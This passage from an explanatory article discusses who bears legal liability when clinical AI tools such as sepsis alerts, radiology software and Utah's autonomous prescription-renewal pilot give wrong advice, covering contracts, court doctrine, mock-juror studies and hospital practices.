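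A contract between a hospital and a software vendor can also determine who eventually pays. It can't remove a patient's right to sue, because the patient isn't a party to it. But if the hospital has promised to cover the vendor's losses, it may have to pay for a software fault. Mello and Guha therefore advise hospitals to negotiate software licences carefully. For example, a hospital could ask the vendor to pay for injuries caused by defects, carry enough insurance to do so and give notice before changing the model. A small hospital may have little power to insist on these terms.

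#### The clinician as safeguard

US courts have long treated the prescribing doctor as a safeguard between a drug company and the patient. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) explain in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, a company meets its duty to warn patients by giving the doctor an adequate warning. The doctor knows the patient and can judge which risks matter to him. If she fails to pass on an important warning, the patient can sue her for malpractice.

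Etkin and Joralemon argue that the doctrine may protect the developer of an alert in the same way, but only from claims about a failure to warn. A patient could still claim that the software was badly designed. They also note that some scholars doubt whether a physician can act as a safeguard when she can't see the software's reasoning. That doubt is serious for sepsis alerts, because the FDA doesn't expect clinicians to have time to check them. If a court protected the developer because a clinician stood between the software and the patient, it would be assuming that she had time to check the alert.

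#### What the override log shows

Electronic records typically store when an alert appeared, who closed it and what reason they chose. In a lawsuit, the patient's lawyer can ask for this log. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), a New York court ordered the hospital to hand over the audit trail of a patient's record, which could show whether a senior doctor had been involved in her care.

If the log shows that a nurse closed a sepsis alert after two seconds, chose "will monitor" and took no vital signs for six hours, it would be damaging evidence, because she stated a plan and didn't carry it out. A nurse who took a full set of observations within minutes could use the same log in her defence. Etkin and Joralemon advise clinicians to record their reasons whenever they accept or reject a decision support suggestion. That is sensible for an unusual decision, but a nurse who wrote a paragraph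 about every false alarm would have less time for patients.

The log can also be evidence against the hospital. If nurses dismissed 95 of the last 100 alerts and nobody asked why, the patient can argue that managers knew staff had stopped taking the alert seriously. But the jury will usually hear in detail about only the override that went wrong. The nurse's lawyer would have to show how many similar alerts she had rightly dismissed that month.

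### How mock jurors judge physicians who disagree with software

Most malpractice claims settle out of court, so researchers use invented cases to study how juries might react. In two experiments, members of the public read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the first, which had more than 1,300 participants. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up with 282.

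| Experiment | What the mock jurors read | Share who judged against the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | No AI was involved | 56% |
| Brown | AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| Brown | AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results were wrong | 33% |
| Brown | AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |
| Penn State | AI found it, and the radiologist then read the scan once | Nearly 75% |
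| Penn State | AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the result | 53% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. If the Brown groups were of equal size, chance could explain the gap between 56% and 50%, but not the rise to nearly 75% when the AI was right. The radiologist's position was therefore clearly worse when the software disagreed, and agreement gave at most slight protection unless jurors knew the software's error rate.

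Treatment advice has a similar effect. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults judged a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and whose patient then came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice faced less blame than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not reduce blame in the same way.

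These results suggest that overriding a correct sepsis alert would look bad to a jury, but they can't show by how much, because the participants did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors. AJMC (2026) also notes that nobody knows whether reading a scan twice would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem. A radiologist who rejects one AI finding is in a different position from a nurse who has already answered 20 false alarms that day. Jurors who knew about those false alarms might be more sympathetic to the nurse, since Michael Bernstein, who led the Brown study, says that people judge radiologists less harshly once they know that AI makes mistakes.

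If clinicians expect jurors to react this way, they have a reason to follow alerts they believe are wrong. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, says patients then face unnecessary tests and anxiety. With sepsis alerts, patients might also get antibiotics they don't need.

### Does the blame fall on the wrong person?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person working in an automated system, such as a nurse responding to an alert, can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the company that made it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes,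 even though automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

The argument fits many hospital alerts. A nurse with several patients doesn't choose the threshold, can't check 60 factors and didn't set the ward's staffing. She can't follow every alert without neglecting her other patients, but if she dismisses one that turns out to be right, she is the person named in the log. Clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* had similar worries. One psychiatrist expected to be liable for following wrong advice because he was the clinician of record, and said that Jordanian law didn't settle whether the hospital or the software company would share the blame.

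There are good reasons to keep a named clinician in charge. She can stop a treatment that isn't working, notice that the software has the wrong weight for the patient, and explain to the family what happened. If she was careless, a licensing board can investigate her and a court can order compensation. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, points out that software has no licence and no professional duties. A patient injured by a system with no named decision-maker might spend years finding out whom to sue.

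This reply justifies holding a clinician responsible for the patient, but not for the design of the alert. A nurse can reasonably answer for whether she examined a flagged patient, but not for a threshold that produces 24 false alerts for every true one. The people who chose or approved that threshold should answer for it, and the law already allows patients to sue them. In practice, a lawyer can more easily show that a nurse closed an alert than that a model has a defect, so the objection remains strong even where the law divides responsibility sensibly.

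### Who answers for software that acts alone?

Autonomous software removes the clinician whom a developer could otherwise blame. Courts have faced a similar situation with medicines. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a child caught polio after receiving a vaccine at a clinic where no doctor had weighed her individual risks. The court held that the manufacturer had to make sure her family was warned. Etkin and Joralemon reason that developers whose AI advises patients directly would also lose the protection of the learned intermediary doctrine, because no doctor weighs the risks for each patient. They don't extend this argument to Utah's prescription renewals, which they say raise separate licensing questions.

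#### The terms in Utah

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic protects the company from some consequences of an error but not from others:

- The state's licensing division won't take action for unlawful conduct over the software's renewals, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement.
- The division also won't enforce certain conduct rules against a Doctronic clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient or other clinicians.
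- Patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have against Doctronic.
- Doctronic has to protect the state office and the licensing division from the cost of any claims.

The rule about named prescribers matters most after physicians stop approving each renewal, because the prescription could then name a physician who has never considered the case and whom the state has agreed not to discipline for it. For now, physicians approve every renewal, so a patient could bring an ordinary malpractice claim against the physician who approved theirs.

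The agreement doesn't require malpractice insurance, but Doctronic says it has a policy that covers the AI, according to Fortune (2026). Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that if patients have problems, "we will take the risk", whether or not the AI caused them. But Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm, Mello notes in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Having insurance doesn't determine whether Doctronic is liable, though it can help pay what the company owes.

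A court might not accept the disclaimer. Etkin and Joralemon describe a 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where a federal court allowed a claim that treated a chatbot as a defective product, despite disclaimers in the company's terms. The ruling came early in the case, which later settled and didn't concern medical care. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello says courts haven't yet decided whether a company like Doctronic has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody has brought them the question.

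A patient would also need evidence. Doctronic has promised the state to log every decision point, but the agreement exempts the software from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The patient might still get the log through a lawsuit or under privacy law, which the agreement leaves in force.

#### The eye-screening company and the AMA

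Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous eye-screening system LumineticsCore, accepts liability for the software's diagnoses when clinics use it as intended, and carries malpractice insurance. A clinic would still be responsible for its own mistakes, such as failing to tell a patient that they need a specialist.

This matches American Medical Association (AMA) policy, under which developers of autonomous clinical software must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, carry suitable insurance and say so in their contracts. The policy also makes any organisation liable if it forces clinicians to use an AI system in a way that prevents them from reducing its risks. But the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, responded to the Utah pilot by warning that AI without physician input "poses serious risks to patients and physicians alike", according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging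 Dr. Algorithm*.

Responsibility is clearer for eye screening than for a sepsis alert, because one company produces the result and has accepted responsibility for it, and a specialist can later compare the photographs with the software's reading. In Utah, fewer people could be responsible than on a hospital ward, but the company's public promise conflicts with its terms of service. The basic legal rules are better established for alerts, but it is harder to divide responsibility between the nurse, the hospital and the developer. Letting software decide therefore makes responsibility clearer only if the developer accepts it in a form that a patient can enforce.

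AI would still not be subject to professional discipline. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a licensing framework for AI. A regulator could then suspend a system after a pattern of errors, as a medical board can suspend a doctor, without waiting for a patient to win a lawsuit.

### What hospitals can do

Hospitals can remove some of the uncertainty before anyone is hurt. Mello and Guha recommend that hospitals assess the liability risk of each tool separately. A sepsis alert needs much closer supervision than a reminder about flu vaccines. In Stanford FSI's *Legal Risks and Rewards of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Mello says that fear of liability is a poor reason to avoid useful tools, because basic responsible practice protects physicians fairly well.

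Each alert should have a named owner, such as a senior doctor with the authority to change the threshold or switch the alert off. Nurses would then know whom to tell about repeated false alarms, and a patient's lawyer could find out who decided to keep the alert on. The owner would also have to approve any plan to drop an older check, such as screening at the start of each shift.

The hospital should also write down what it expects staff to do after an alert. For example, the nurse might have 15 minutes to see the patient and record his pulse, blood pressure and mental state, with a named colleague to cover her breaks. The rule has to be realistic, because if the ward has too few nurses to meet the limit, the written rule becomes evidence that the hospital failed to meet its own standard, and the nurse is blamed for a staffing decision.

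The hospital should record who answered each sepsis alert, what they found and whether the patient had sepsis. It should also check a sample of patients without alerts, because a log of overridden alerts can't show which patients the software missed. These records would let whoever is responsible for the alert correct a bad threshold, and let a nurse show a jury how often the alert was wrong. They could also prove that the hospital knew about a problem and did nothing. But a hospital gains little by not keeping records for that reason, because a patient can argue that failing to monitor the alert was itself negligent.
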